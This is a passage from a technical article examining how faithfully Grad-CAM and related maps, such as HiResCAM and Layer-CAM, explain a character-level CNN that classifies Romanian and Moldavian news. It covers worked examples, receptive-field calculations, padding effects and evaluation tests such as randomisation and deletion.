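| Filter 1, output | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Filter 1, gradient | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Filter 2, output | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
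| Filter 2, gradient | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Grad-CAM map** | **4** | **0** | **1** | **0** | |

Filter 1 has a weight of (0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1, and filter 2 has a weight of (0 + 2 + 0 − 2)/4 = 0. The map is therefore 1 × (4, 0, 1, 0) + 0 × (0, 3, 0, 0) = (4, 0, 1, 0). The ReLU leaves it unchanged because it has no negative values.

The topic word, *alegeri*, receives four fifths of the map's total, *pînă* receives the rest, and *cînd* receives nothing. A researcher would probably conclude that the network had used a topic shortcut, but the map may be wrong. *Cînd* receives nothing because only filter 2 responds to it, and an equally large negative gradient at the padding cancels that filter's positive gradient at *cînd*.

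### Why the method averages the gradients

Grad-CAM generalises an older method called class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks of a particular form. In these networks, the last convolutional layer leads straight to an average over positions, and each class score is a weighted sum of the averages:

*y* = Σₖ *w*ₖ · (1/*T*) Σₜ *A*ₖ(*t*)

The gradient here is *w*ₖ/*T* at every position, so averaging over positions doesn't change it. Before the ReLU, the map's values also sum exactly to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the average for networks with more complicated upper layers, where it is only an approximation.

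The approximation is somewhat plausible for text because *cînd* suggests Moldova wherever it occurs, so a filter that detects it should have much the same effect at the start of a sentence as at the end. But the fully connected layers in the Romanian network don't guarantee this, and they can give the same filter a positive gradient in one place and a negative one in another.

Padding makes the approximation worse. In the example, averaging over only the three positions with text would give both filters a weight of 2/3 and a map of about (2.7, 2, 0.7). *Cînd* would go from no shading to the second-highest value. Padding fills one position in four in the example, but the average news sentence in MOROCO leaves 84% of a 1,000-character input empty, so most of the gradients in the average come from positions without text. Few training sentences are long enough to reach the later positions, so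 the network has had little chance to learn what a filter's response there should mean. A researcher can avoid the problem by averaging only over positions that contain text.

### Choosing which score to explain

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score before softmax. The probability after softmax is less convenient because it hardly changes once the network is confident. In a two-class network, its gradient equals P(1 − P) times the gradient of the score difference, where P is the probability of the class. At P = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, so the map keeps its shape but its values are about a hundred times smaller.

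A single class score has a different drawback when there are only two classes. Suppose a phrase raises the Moldavian score by 1 and the Romanian score by 3. A map of the Moldavian score would shade the phrase as evidence for Moldavian, even though the phrase would lower the probability of Moldavian from 50% to 12% if the two scores were otherwise equal.

The difference *y*(M) − *y*(R) avoids this because it alone determines the probability, and Grad-CAM works with any differentiable quantity. The difference also removes an effect of random initialization. With the standard training objective, each step changes the final-layer weights for the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, so the sum of each pair of weights keeps its random starting value. That sum affects a map of one score but cancels out of the difference.

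Găman and Ionescu do not specify which score they used.

### What the ReLU hides

The ReLU makes sense for images, the original setting. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should highlight only the cat, and negative values are likely to lie on other objects. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the requested class and located objects less accurately.

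In a choice between two dialects, negative values are evidence for the other dialect, so the researcher needs to see them too. Suppose a Moldovan article contains *cînd* but also mentions the European funds. A map for Moldavian that omits negative values could shade *cînd* and leave the mention of the funds blank, as if it had no effect, even if it had pushed the network strongly towards Romanian.

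Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to compute a second map, which shows the evidence against the class. If the score is the difference between the two classes, this second map is the map for Romanian. A researcher can then skip the ReLU and print positive values in one colour and negative values in another. Găman and Ionescu use ten shades of red for Moldavian texts and ten shades of blue for Romanian ones, but each text gets only one colour, so their maps show no opposing evidence.

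Even a map that keeps both positive and negative values can hide opposing contributions at the same position. If one filter contributes +3 at a word and another contributes −3, the map shows zero there.

### Which version of the last layer

In this network, "the last convolutional layer" could mean the feature maps before pooling, after pooling or after the squeeze-and-excitation block. Before pooling, each filter's gradient is zero at two of every three positions, because pooling keeps only the highest output in each group of three. The map can still shade those two positions, because Grad-CAM averages the filter's gradient over all positions and uses that average as the filter's weight everywhere.

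Whether the feature maps come from before or after the block makes a subtler difference. A filter's weight reflects only its direct effect on the score if the maps come from after the block. If they come from before it, the weight also includes the filter's influence on how much the block scales all the other filters. This influence works through the average of the whole feature map, so it is equally large at every position.

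Găman and Ionescu give no formula for their maps. They write that they used the weights learned by the last convolutional layer and the locations preserved in the activation maps. Taken literally, this does not describe Grad-CAM, which uses averaged gradients as weights rather than learned parameters. They probably followed the standard computation, since they name Grad-CAM and cite the original paper, but their description is not detailed enough to reproduce the maps exactly. It would need to specify the layer, the score, the treatment of padding and the scaling of the colours.

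### Other versions for text

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, adapted the method to networks that read words. Their filters cover two, three or four words, and max-pooling over the whole text keeps only the highest output of each filter. Every filter thus has a single output *v*ₖ, which comes from one phrase, and a single gradient. Their method, Grad-CAM-Text, scores the phrase as

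*E*ₖ = max(∂*y*/∂*v*ₖ, 0) × *v*ₖ

The method then adds up the scores of all phrases that contain a given word. It doesn't average over positions, so gradients at different positions can't cancel out as they did for *cînd*. It also discards negative gradients filter by filter, before adding anything up. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the evidence against the class.

One of their examples is a lukewarm product review that the network narrowly classified as positive. Grad-CAM-Text highlighted "comfortably in my hand" as evidence, but the reviewer had written that the handles *didn't fit* comfortably. The highlighted phrase is four words long, the width of the largest filters, and the negation is just outside it.

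Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also tested whether such explanations help people, scoring answers from −1 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right). When participants guessed the network's prediction from the highlighted phrases alone, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.65 on product reviews and 0.53 on scientific abstracts, compared with 0.12 and 0.29 for random phrases. When participants used the highlighted phrases to decide which of two networks was better, it scored 0.07 and −0.03, and the score on reviews was not significantly better than random highlighting. The second result is more worrying for dialect research, where the map is meant to expose a network that uses the wrong cues. Phrases that suit the predicted label can look convincing even when they come from the worse network.

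*Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* (Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski, 2020) stays closer to the original. It gives one value to each token (a word or part of a word) in a sentence from a court decision. It mainly adds two measures that replace inspecting maps by eye. The first is the share of tokens whose value exceeds a chosen fraction of the map's maximum. In the four-position example, a fraction of 0.15 sets the threshold at 0.6, and two positions exceed it, so the share is 50%. The second measure takes two maps of the same sentence and divides the number of tokens highlighted in both by the number highlighted in at least one.

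With the fraction set at 0.15, Górski and colleagues compared networks that used different word representations to classify sentences from veterans' appeals. For two networks with accuracies of 79% and 85%, the maps overlapped by only 44% on average. Networks with similar accuracy can thus produce rather different maps. One could use the same measure to check whether retraining the Romanian network from a different random start changes its maps. Găman and Ionescu do not report this comparison.

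*Every Character Counts* (Chiper and Ionescu, 2025), a study of phishing emails, gives the Grad-CAM formulas for characters. They match the one-dimensional derivation above and use the score before softmax. The average runs over the full input length of 1,500 characters, including any padding. The convolutional network is similar to the Romanian one, with three convolutions and squeeze-and-excitation, and the maps come from its final convolutional block.

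Chiper and Ionescu also apply the formulas to two recurrent networks, which process a text one character at a time and carry an internal state forward. The states at all positions replace the feature maps. These networks average their states before the final classification layer, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM's averaging step loses nothing. Location is less clear, however, because the state at one character also reflects the characters before it and, in the network that reads in both directions, those after it. Shading on a letter may be due to something elsewhere in the email.

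In correctly detected phishing emails, the maps highlight web addresses, formatting code and capitalised phrases such as "CLICK HERE". In a legitimate email wrongly flagged as phishing, they highlight symbols in program code. These patterns are plausible, but inspection is the study's only check on them.

The formulas apply when the map has one value per character, as it does in the recurrent networks. In the Romanian network, pooling leaves far fewer positions than characters, so a researcher must stretch the map to the length of the text before reading it.

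## Tracing a highlighted region back to characters

Each value in a Grad-CAM map belongs to one position in a convolutional layer, and dozens of characters can affect that position. This stretch of characters is called its receptive field. To interpret the shading on a word, a researcher has to know how long the receptive field is and where it is in the text.

### Calculating the receptive field

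The calculation tracks the length of the receptive field and the spacing between neighbouring positions, both in characters. Both are 1 at the input. A layer of width *w* lengthens the receptive field by (*w* − 1) times the current spacing, then multiplies the spacing by its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. The Romanian network's convolutions have a stride of 1, and its pooling layers have a stride of 3.

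Butnaru and Ionescu don't report receptive fields, so the figures below are calculated from their published architecture, assuming the convolutions use no zero-padding.

| Layer | Width | Receptive field | Spacing | Positions (1,000 characters) | Positions (5,000 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 994 | 4,994 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 331 | 1,664 |
| Convolution 2 | 7 | 27 | 3 | 325 | 1,658 |
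| Pooling 2 | 3 | 33 | 9 | 108 | 552 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 51 | 9 | 106 | 550 |
| Pooling 3 | 3 | 69 | 27 | 35 | 183 |

Each position at the last convolution covers 51 characters, about a third of an average news sentence, and the next position's window starts nine characters later. Adding zeros at the edges would increase the number of positions from 106 to 111 without changing the receptive field or the spacing. A map taken after the third pooling step is even coarser.

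A letter in the middle of a text therefore falls within five or six map positions, each of which covers 51 characters, 25 on either side of its centre. A word may be highlighted because of letters several words away.

In the invented sentence *alegeri vor fi cînd decide parlamentul, nu pînă atunci*, the first map position covers everything from *alegeri* to the first three letters of *atunci*. This span includes the topic word *alegeri* and both dialect cues, *cînd* and *pînă*, so a high value could come from any of them or from a combination. The second position leaves out *alegeri* but still covers both cues and the word for parliament. The map alone cannot show that the network used the letter *î* rather than the rest of the phrase.

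The 51 characters probably don't matter equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that in image networks, influence tends to fall off from the centre of a receptive field roughly like a bell curve, because central inputs have more routes to the output. If we ignore the choice of filter at each layer, the central character in the Romanian network has 49 routes to a given map position, while the two outermost characters have one each. If all routes counted equally, the middle 21 characters would account for about two thirds of the influence.

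This is only a rough guide to a trained network. Max-pooling keeps one output in three, so most paths are inactive for any particular text, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective receptive field can grow during training. Letters near the centre are more likely to cause a high value, but a filter can learn to depend on a letter near the edge.

### Stretching the map over the text

The network produces only 106 values for 1,000 characters, about one for every nine, so a researcher has to stretch them to colour the text. The usual method for images is bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with intermediate values. On text, the equivalent produces shading that changes gradually from letter to letter, as if each letter had been measured separately. Găman and Ionescu describe their shades as the importance of each character and don't explain how they stretched the map.

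Stretching can also put the shading in the wrong place. If the convolutions don't add zeros at the edges, the first of the 106 positions is centred on the 26th character, but stretching the map to 1,000 characters assigns its value to about the first nine. In the invented sentence, a strong response to *cînd* at that position would appear as dark shading on *alegeri*, and a reader would mistake a dialect cue for a topic shortcut. The error is about 20 characters at the start of the input, where the first sentence is. It disappears near the middle and then grows in the other direction. If the convolutions do add zeros, the stretched map lines up with the text. Placing each value at the centre of its receptive field is correct in both cases.

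In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) argue that interpolation ignores how much of the input each map position covers. They instead spread each map value over the input as a bell curve fitted to the effective receptive field. In the image network they studied, the curve had a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, twice the spacing between map positions.

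They tested the maps by masking each image according to its map and measuring how much confidence the network lost. The average loss was 21.9% with their maps and 46.6% with Grad-CAM's. But their maps tended to highlight wider areas, which leaves more of the image visible. When they kept exactly half the pixels of every image, the losses were 39.9% with their maps and 47.9% with Grad-CAM's. They had also replaced Grad-CAM's averaged weights, so the smaller losses can't be attributed entirely to the spreading.

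For the Romanian network, counting routes gives a standard deviation of about ten characters. Spreading the values this way would make the shading broader and less impressive, but readers could better judge how uncertain the location is.

### Gates that depend on the whole text

The receptive field's limit of 51 characters applies only to the direct path through the convolutions and pooling layers. Before the last convolution, two squeeze-and-excitation blocks scale the feature maps by weights, or gates, that depend on the whole input. A word 600 characters away can therefore change the value at *cînd*.

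A gate scales all positions of a feature map equally, so it cannot move that filter's peak, but it can change the balance between filters. If one filter responds to *cînd* and another to *alegeri*, a gate that weakens the second shifts the combined map towards *cînd*. One distant word probably has little effect, since an output of 5 at one of 331 positions raises the average by only 0.015. A spelling that recurs throughout an article could have a larger effect.

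The simplest remedy is to train the network without these blocks, which costs little accuracy. The 51-character limit then holds exactly.

### Padding in the average

Unless the researcher masks the padding, it also dominates the averages that Grad-CAM uses as filter weights. For a 150-character sentence in a 1,000-character input, 12 of the 106 map positions cover only text, 5 cover both text and padding, and 89 cover only padding.

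Filters can also respond to padding. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, traced each filter's highest output back to the phrase that caused it. In one short product review, three of ten filters had their highest output on a phrase that included padding. Their network took words as input, but a character-level filter could likewise respond to a full stop followed by padding, which would indicate where the text ends.

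Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Mind the Pad* that padding the edges of an input with zeros distorts the feature maps of image networks and can suppress responses near the border. The Romanian network has not been tested for a similar effect at the start of a text.

Averaging over the 17 positions that contain text removes most of the problem. A more thorough remedy, HiResCAM, does not average at all. It multiplies each filter's output by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the filters:

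*H*(*t*) = ReLU(Σₖ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*t*) · *A*ₖ(*t*))

In the earlier example with two filters and four positions, Grad-CAM gave *alegeri* 4, *cînd* 0 and *pînă* 1. HiResCAM gives them 0, 6 and 2. The conclusion changes from the classifier relying on a topic shortcut to it relying on dialect cues, although the network and the sentence are the same.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on an image network they built so that the bottom 24% of each image could not affect the output. On two sets of 100 images, the Euclidean norm of Grad-CAM's values in this strip was about 22% of the norm of the whole map. HiResCAM's values there were zero.

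Stretching the map still causes errors in HiResCAM. Its maps were blank over 61% of the image, so they left out a large area the network could use. Pixels in that area affected map positions higher up because they fell within those positions' receptive fields, but stretching assigned all the credit to the higher area. On text, an unshaded word may likewise have contributed to the score.

### Ten shades and unshaded spaces

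Găman and Ionescu divide the importance values into ten shades. If the steps are equal, two words whose values differ by almost a tenth of the range can have the same shade, and two words with nearly equal values can have different shades if a boundary falls between them. A difference of one shade is therefore not evidence of a real difference in importance, though this matters less than the uncertainty about location.

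Spaces are left unshaded to make the text easier to read, so a continuous band in the map looks like a set of separately scored words. This also hides a possible cue, because the network treats a space like any other character. A filter can use the space to distinguish *î* at the start of a word from *î* inside one, a difference that matters in Romanian spelling.

The choice of scale affects interpretation most. Researchers commonly divide each map by its own maximum before colouring it, so the darkest shade appears in every text with any positive value. Suppose the highest value is 20 in one sentence and 0.2 in another. The darkest words in both have the same shade, though the second value is a hundred times smaller. Găman and Ionescu don't specify whether they scaled each text separately. If they did, readers can compare shades within a sentence but not between sentences.

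A common scale for all texts would allow such comparisons, but it would leave some texts almost white. Another option is to print each map's maximum and the difference between the two class scores beside the text. Padding also has to be masked before scaling, since a high value there would make all the actual words look pale.

### Sharper maps and their costs

The easiest way to get a finer map is to take it from an earlier layer. At the second convolution, each position covers 27 characters, and positions are three characters apart. At the first, each covers seven characters, and they are one character apart, which is fine enough to separate *cînd* from *alegeri*. But an early filter responds only to a short string, and its effect on the score depends on later layers. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects progressively worse at earlier layers.

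Part of the trouble is that Grad-CAM gives each filter a single averaged weight. Layer-CAM instead weights each position by the positive part of its gradient, and *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) credits this change with making early layers usable. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) argues that averaged weights can work there too, once the noise in early feature maps is reduced. Both papers study images. Layer-CAM also discards negative gradients, so a researcher comparing two dialects would need a second map for the opposing evidence.

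Gradient times input goes all the way back to the embeddings. For the character at position *i*, with embedding values *e*(*i*, *d*), its score is

*s*(*i*) = Σ_d *e*(*i*, *d*) · ∂*y*/∂*e*(*i*, *d*)

where the sum runs over the 128 values. This takes one backward pass and gives every letter its own positive or negative score, with no stretching. The gradient, however, describes the effect of a tiny change in those 128 values, and no tiny change turns *î* into another letter. The scores can also jump between neighbouring letters when a different output wins in a pooling group.

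A more direct method is to delete one character at a time and record how much the score changes. This requires a separate run for each character, but Găman and Ionescu report that the network takes only about one millisecond per article. At that speed, a 150-character sentence would take about 0.15 seconds and a 5,000-character article about five seconds.

Deleting a letter moves all later text one place to the left, which changes the groups of three used in max-pooling. The score may then change even if the letter itself was irrelevant. Replacing the letter with a blank keeps everything else in place, but creates strings such as *c nd* that are rare in the training data. Single-letter tests also underestimate repeated cues. If *cînd* and *pînă* are each enough for a Moldavian label, removing the *î* from either one may change the score little.

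The last option is to build a network that keeps one output per input unit. Guélorget, Icard and colleagues (2021) did this in *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news*, with a classifier that labels news articles as biased or legitimate. Its three convolutional layers use filters five tokens wide, with no pooling between layers and zeros at the edges, so every token keeps its own position. The network then averages once over positions and computes the class scores from that average. Class activation mapping therefore gives each position's exact contribution, positive or negative, without stretching the map to match the input.

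Even these scores can reflect the six tokens on either side of a word, because three filters of width 5 give a receptive field of 13 tokens. Guélorget and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging a word's score over all its occurrences. For example, "entire" had a high average score for bias over 2,246 occurrences. The neighbours vary from one occurrence to the next, so much of their influence should cancel out. The same averaging would help with *cînd* in the Romanian corpus, but not with a word that nearly always appears in the same phrase.

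A Romanian version with the existing filter widths of 7, 7 and 3 but no pooling would have one map position per character and a receptive field of 15 characters. That is too short to cover the 18 characters of *fondurile europene*, so the network might lose accuracy by missing longer phrases. The more serious problem is that it would be a different network from the one that scored 93.0%. Its maps would show which cues can separate the two countries' news, but the original network may have relied on other cues.

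## Checking that the map shows what the network used

In the four-position example, Grad-CAM's map is (4, 0, 1, 0), which points to the topic word *alegeri*. HiResCAM's map is (0, 6, 2, 0), which points to the dialect cues *cînd* and *pînă*.

If the layers above the feature maps are linear, the Moldavian score is the sum of every filter output times its gradient, plus a constant that is the same for every text. The sum is 8, with 6 from *cînd* and 2 from *pînă*. Setting the response to *cînd* to zero lowers the sum to 2, while setting the response to *alegeri* to zero leaves it at 8 because the gradient there is zero. The topic word contributed nothing to the score, so HiResCAM's map is correct.

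Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of error in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. They arrange the gradients in a table with a row for each position and a column for each filter. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every number in a column with the column's average. In the example, the squared gradients add up to 16 and the squared errors from this replacement add up to 12. Their alternative finds the single pattern over positions that best fits all the columns when scaled separately for each one. This reduces the squared errors to 4 and gives the map (0, 3, 1, 0), which ranks the words correctly.

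The fitted pattern provably never has a larger error than Grad-CAM's flat one. This error measures how well a map predicts the effect of small changes in the filter outputs, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the map picks out the right words.

### What the architecture guarantees

Draelos and Carin (2020) introduced HiResCAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and showed that its accuracy depends on what follows the last convolutional layer. In the table, "exact" means that the map's values before the ReLU equal each position's contribution to the score, up to a constant factor.

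| Layers after the last convolution | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average over positions, then one fully connected layer | Exact | Exact |
| One fully connected layer | Not guaranteed | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

With an average over positions, both methods give the same map as class activation mapping. The Romanian network belongs in the last row because it has two hidden layers and an output layer in addition to the pooling and the squeeze-and-excitation block.

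If the network has a hidden layer, HiResCAM can leave out words that affect the score. For example, let *a* and *b* be the filter outputs at *cînd* and *pînă*, and suppose the Moldavian score is 4 − ReLU(4 − *a* − *b*). Without either word, the score is 0. If one word is present with an output of 4, the score is 4, and adding the other word doesn't change it. In a sentence with both words, a slight change in either output has no effect, so both gradients are zero and HiResCAM leaves both words blank, even though the score would be 0 without them.

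A researcher can detect this by summing the HiResCAM map before the ReLU and comparing the total with the drop in score after setting all the filter outputs to zero. Both numbers are 8 in the four-position example, but here the total is 0 and the drop is 4. A close match is only weak evidence that the map is accurate, because errors at different positions can cancel.

Draelos and Carin also measured how far Grad-CAM's maps were from the true ones. They trained two image networks that end in one fully connected layer, so the true contribution of each position was known. They tested the networks on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's average distance from the true map ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the same network. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as the proof guarantees. The distances show that Grad-CAM's maps were wrong,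 but not how often they would mislead a reader.

People tended to find Grad-CAM's maps more convincing than HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM's were less accurate. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which method had produced each map. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighting to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. But a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a faithful map would then highlight the tracks. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also cautions that sharp maps can be unfaithful and that a faithful map can reveal an unwanted shortcut. Similarly, a linguist who hopes to find dialect words may prefer whichever map highlights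 those words.

### Shading where the network cannot look

A more objective test is to cut part of the input off from the score and check whether Grad-CAM still shades it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found shading in a strip of each image that could not affect the output. They also proved that this should be expected in a simple untrained network with one convolution, max-pooling and one linear layer, when all the weights from the lower half of the feature maps are set to zero. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value in that half is positive wherever the image is not completely black.

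The averaged gradients come from the visible half, but Grad-CAM applies them at every position, including the hidden ones. In an untrained network these averages are random, so the weighted sum at a hidden position is as likely to be positive as negative. The ReLU then removes the negative sums, which would otherwise cancel the positive ones.

The theorem covers only untrained networks, so the experiment with a trained one matters more. That network's top five predictions included the correct label for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the cut, so it was a realistic classifier. Each test image showed two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one mostly in the hidden strip. Shading on the hidden animal would therefore look sensible. The equivalent in text is an article with *cînd* in both the first and last paragraphs. Grad-CAM could shade both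 occurrences even if the upper layers did not use the second.

Of the eight methods tested, only HiResCAM left the strip blank. The network had three fully connected layers, so Draelos and Carin's guarantee did not cover it. HiResCAM still passed because a position with no connection to the score has a gradient of zero in any architecture. But a zero gradient does not prove that the network ignored a word, as the example with two sufficient cues shows.

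The same test would suit the Romanian network. A researcher could cut the connections from the second half of the feature maps to the first fully connected layer, retrain the network, and measure how much of each Grad-CAM map falls on the second half of the text. The researcher would first have to remove the squeeze-and-excitation blocks, because their averages would carry information from the second half past the cut.

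### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set the lower standard that a map should change if the network loses what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

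Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training.

A map that depends on the weights can pass these tests and still be wrong. Grad-CAM's map, (4, 0, 1, 0), would change if the weights did, but most of its shading is on a word that contributed nothing. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present the tests as a way to rule methods out.

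Even a failed sanity check can be hard to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, an untrained network may respond to the digit too, so similar maps before and after training could both be right. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. They conclude that the tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

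Randomisation is still worth trying on a text classifier, because it takes little effort and the results can be surprising. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and three related models. For each text, they took the highest-scoring quarter of tokens in a trained model and in a copy with randomised upper layers, then measured the overlap as Górski and colleagues did for legal texts. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%. The overlap averaged 69% with plain gradients and 29% with SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution by removing many different combinations of tokens.

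Zafar and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, and they left the pretrained lower layers intact, which may explain much of the overlap. The Romanian network has no pretrained part, so a researcher can randomise all of it, including the character embeddings.

### Retraining from another random start

Zafar and colleagues also retrained the upper layers from a second random start. The two trained models agreed on the vast majority of predictions, but with plain gradients their most important tokens overlapped by only 68%, about the same as with the randomised copy. With SHAP, the overlap was 65% between the two trained models, compared with 29% for the randomised copy.

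Some of this disagreement comes from the explanation method. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared several methods on the same ten BERT models, which differed only in their random initialization. The paper's own method, ALTI, gave more similar results across the models than gradient-based methods did. But consistency alone doesn't show that a method identifies what the network used, since a method that always shaded the first word would also be perfectly consistent.

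The networks may also use different cues. An article that contains *cînd*, *pînă* and the name of a Moldovan institution has three cues for the same label, and two networks could learn to favour different ones. A researcher can test this by making two copies of a set of texts, removing the words highlighted for network A from one copy and those highlighted for network B from the other, and measuring how each removal changes both networks' scores. If each network's score falls most when its own highlighted words are removed, the networks use different cues. If it makes no difference which network's words are removed, the maps do not show what distinguishes the networks.

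Comparing larger units also helps. In 8 of 12 comparisons in *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP scores for whole sentences were more stable across random starts than scores for tokens. For a character-level map, a researcher could sum the values within each word or phrase before comparing networks, since a shift of a few letters would otherwise count as disagreement.

### Comparing two methods on one network

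HiResCAM uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM, so computing both maps takes almost no extra computation. If they shade different words, the difference comes from Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients, and its map of that text needs another check before anyone relies on it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the map is right, because both methods can miss a cue whose gradient is zero.

Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM in *Through the Static*, using networks that classify malicious software from images of each file's bytes. They masked the regions that the maps marked as unimportant and trained new classifiers on the rest. HiResCAM's maps worked better for this than Grad-CAM's. This is only indirect evidence that HiResCAM's maps are more accurate, since the regions most useful to a new classifier need not be the ones the original network used.

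Speech poses a similar problem, because people cannot tell by looking at a spectrogram what identifies a speaker. In *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) compared three relatives of Grad-CAM, namely Layer-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, on a network with squeeze-and-excitation blocks. Layer-CAM weights each position separately. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients to compute each filter's weight. Score-CAM masks the input with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight.

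On recordings of one person, the three methods did about equally well. Li and colleagues then placed the target speaker's voice between two passages by someone else, and the network identified the target in only 15.4% of cases. Masking the recordings with Layer-CAM's maps, combined over four layers, raised this to 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for the other two methods. They concluded that only Layer-CAM was reliable for speaker recognition.

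That ranking may not carry over to other networks. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the final classification layer of a network for brain scans, then compared the order of importance in each map with the original order. The correlation was 0.92 for Layer-CAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. A map that hardly depends on the classifier could not have shown a difference between two speakers, so Layer-CAM evidently behaves differently in the two networks.

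The test with joined recordings is easy to adapt to text. A researcher could join a Romanian sentence and a Moldovan one, compute the map for the Moldavian class, and check how much of it falls on the Moldovan half. The researcher would need to try each pair in both orders and use many pairs, because some Moldovan sentences contain no cue.

### Deleting the highlighted characters

In a deletion test, the researcher removes the parts with the highest map values first and records the class score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score falls quickly. The table shows this test for the four-position example, assuming that the upper layers are linear and each word affects only its own position.

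| Moldavian score after removing | 0 words | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM order | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| HiResCAM order | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random order, on average | 8 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 0 |

Grad-CAM does worse than chance here because the word it ranks first, *alegeri*, has no effect. A researcher can therefore use this test to find the error without knowing about HiResCAM.

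Grad-CAM often does much better on real networks. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a test on 200 images of hand signs. Parts of each image were removed step by step, and the area under the deletion curve gave the average probability of the predicted class along the way. It was 0.081 when the parts Grad-CAM ranked most important were removed first, and 0.211 when parts were removed in random order. An insertion test, which starts from an empty image and restores the parts, gave 0.888 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.605 in random order.

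For text, a fair random control removes the same number of stretches as Grad-CAM highlights, of the same lengths, from random places in the text but never from the padding. Grad-CAM marks stretches of about 51 characters in the Romanian network, and removing 51 characters scattered at random could damage dozens of words. Li and colleagues had this problem with speech, where random masking lowered accuracy quickly because scattered noise is so harmful.

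The test result can also depend on what replaces the deleted characters. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the ranking of explanation methods changed substantially with what replaced the deleted regions. For text, a researcher can run the test twice, once cutting the characters out and once replacing them with blanks. If a map beats the random control both times, the side effects of how the characters were removed probably don't fully explain the result.

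Beating random deletion does not prove that a map shows what the network used. Zafar and colleagues counted how many tokens they had to remove before the predicted label changed. For BERT on film reviews, they had to remove 58% of the tokens in random order, 46% in the order given by plain gradients and 10% in the order given by SHAP. But the methods also beat random order on models with randomised upper layers. A researcher should therefore repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network and check that the map's advantage over random order is clearly larger in the trained one.

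Some popular measures are more likely to give bad maps good scores. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that gave no clue to the answer, so the correct map was known. Average Drop, which measures how much the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted area is kept, agreed least with the correct maps. On ordinary photographs, a meaningless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well on Average Drop as real maps did.

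A measure called ROAD performed better. It removes the most important parts from one copy of the input and the least important parts from another, then compares the two scores. For Romanian text, this would mean deleting the darkest stretches from one copy and the palest from the other. ROAD depends only on the order of the values, so a good result does not show that a word shaded twice as dark matters twice as much.

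Deletion tests also suggest that averaging the gradients sometimes does little harm. On 180 photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.361 for Grad-CAM and 0.341 for HiResCAM, with insertion areas of 0.837 and 0.854. However, they used EfficientNets, which normally average over positions before the final layer, keeping the gradients fairly even. The Romanian network can weight each position separately, so Grad-CAM could be less accurate there.

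### Retraining with an average over positions

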